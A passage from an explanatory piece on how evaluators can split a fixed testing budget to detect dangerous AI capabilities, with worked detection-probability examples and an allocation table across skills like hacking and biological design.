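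In one example, the threshold is level 5 and the model eventually reaches level 10. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the evaluators have few tests above level 6 and sensitivity there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive lowers it to about 9%.

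Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current level underestimate the danger by more and more as models improve. Those who test only near the threshold don't see the danger approaching, so they may have nothing ready when it arrives. Bova and colleagues also warn that starting late is expensive, because evaluators then have to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

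The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, and it has only one scale of danger. Bova and colleagues leave the case of several related capabilities as an open question. Their exponential formula does suggest a way to divide money among separate skills, by choosing the budgets b that minimise:

expected loss = Σ wᵢ × exp(−a × bᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the chance that the model has skill i multiplied by the harm if evaluators miss it, and a is how much each unit of money improves detection. The table shows the best way to divide 10 units of money when a is 0.5, using invented weights.

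| Skill | Weight | Budget | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 8 | 4.7 | 9% |
| Biological design | 4 | 3.3 | 19% |
| Persuasion | 2 | 1.9 | 38% |
| Identifying authors | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The expected loss is about 2.8, compared with 4.2 if every skill gets 2.5 units. The skill of identifying authors gets no units because the first unit assigned to it would prevent less harm than the last unit assigned to any other skill. This is sensible if the weights are right, but it also shows how a careful planner could end up never testing for an unusual skill.

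The answer changes if the planner accounts for uncertainty about the weights. If there is a 90% chance that the weight for identifying authors is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 20, the average is 2.45, which is more than the weight for persuasion, so the skill should get a share of the money. A planner who used only the most likely value, 0.5, would give it none.

The same reasoning can justify paying for an open-ended search. Fifty unlisted skills with a weight of 0.1 each would get no money individually, but their combined weight is 5, which is more than the weight of biological design. With the numbers in the table, a search that covered all 50 at once would be worth funding if it were at least 15% as good at detecting each skill as a targeted test.

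Testing strongly correlated skills takes less money than the formula suggests, because a test of one also gives evidence about the others. A skill that correlates only weakly with the others on the list needs its own test.
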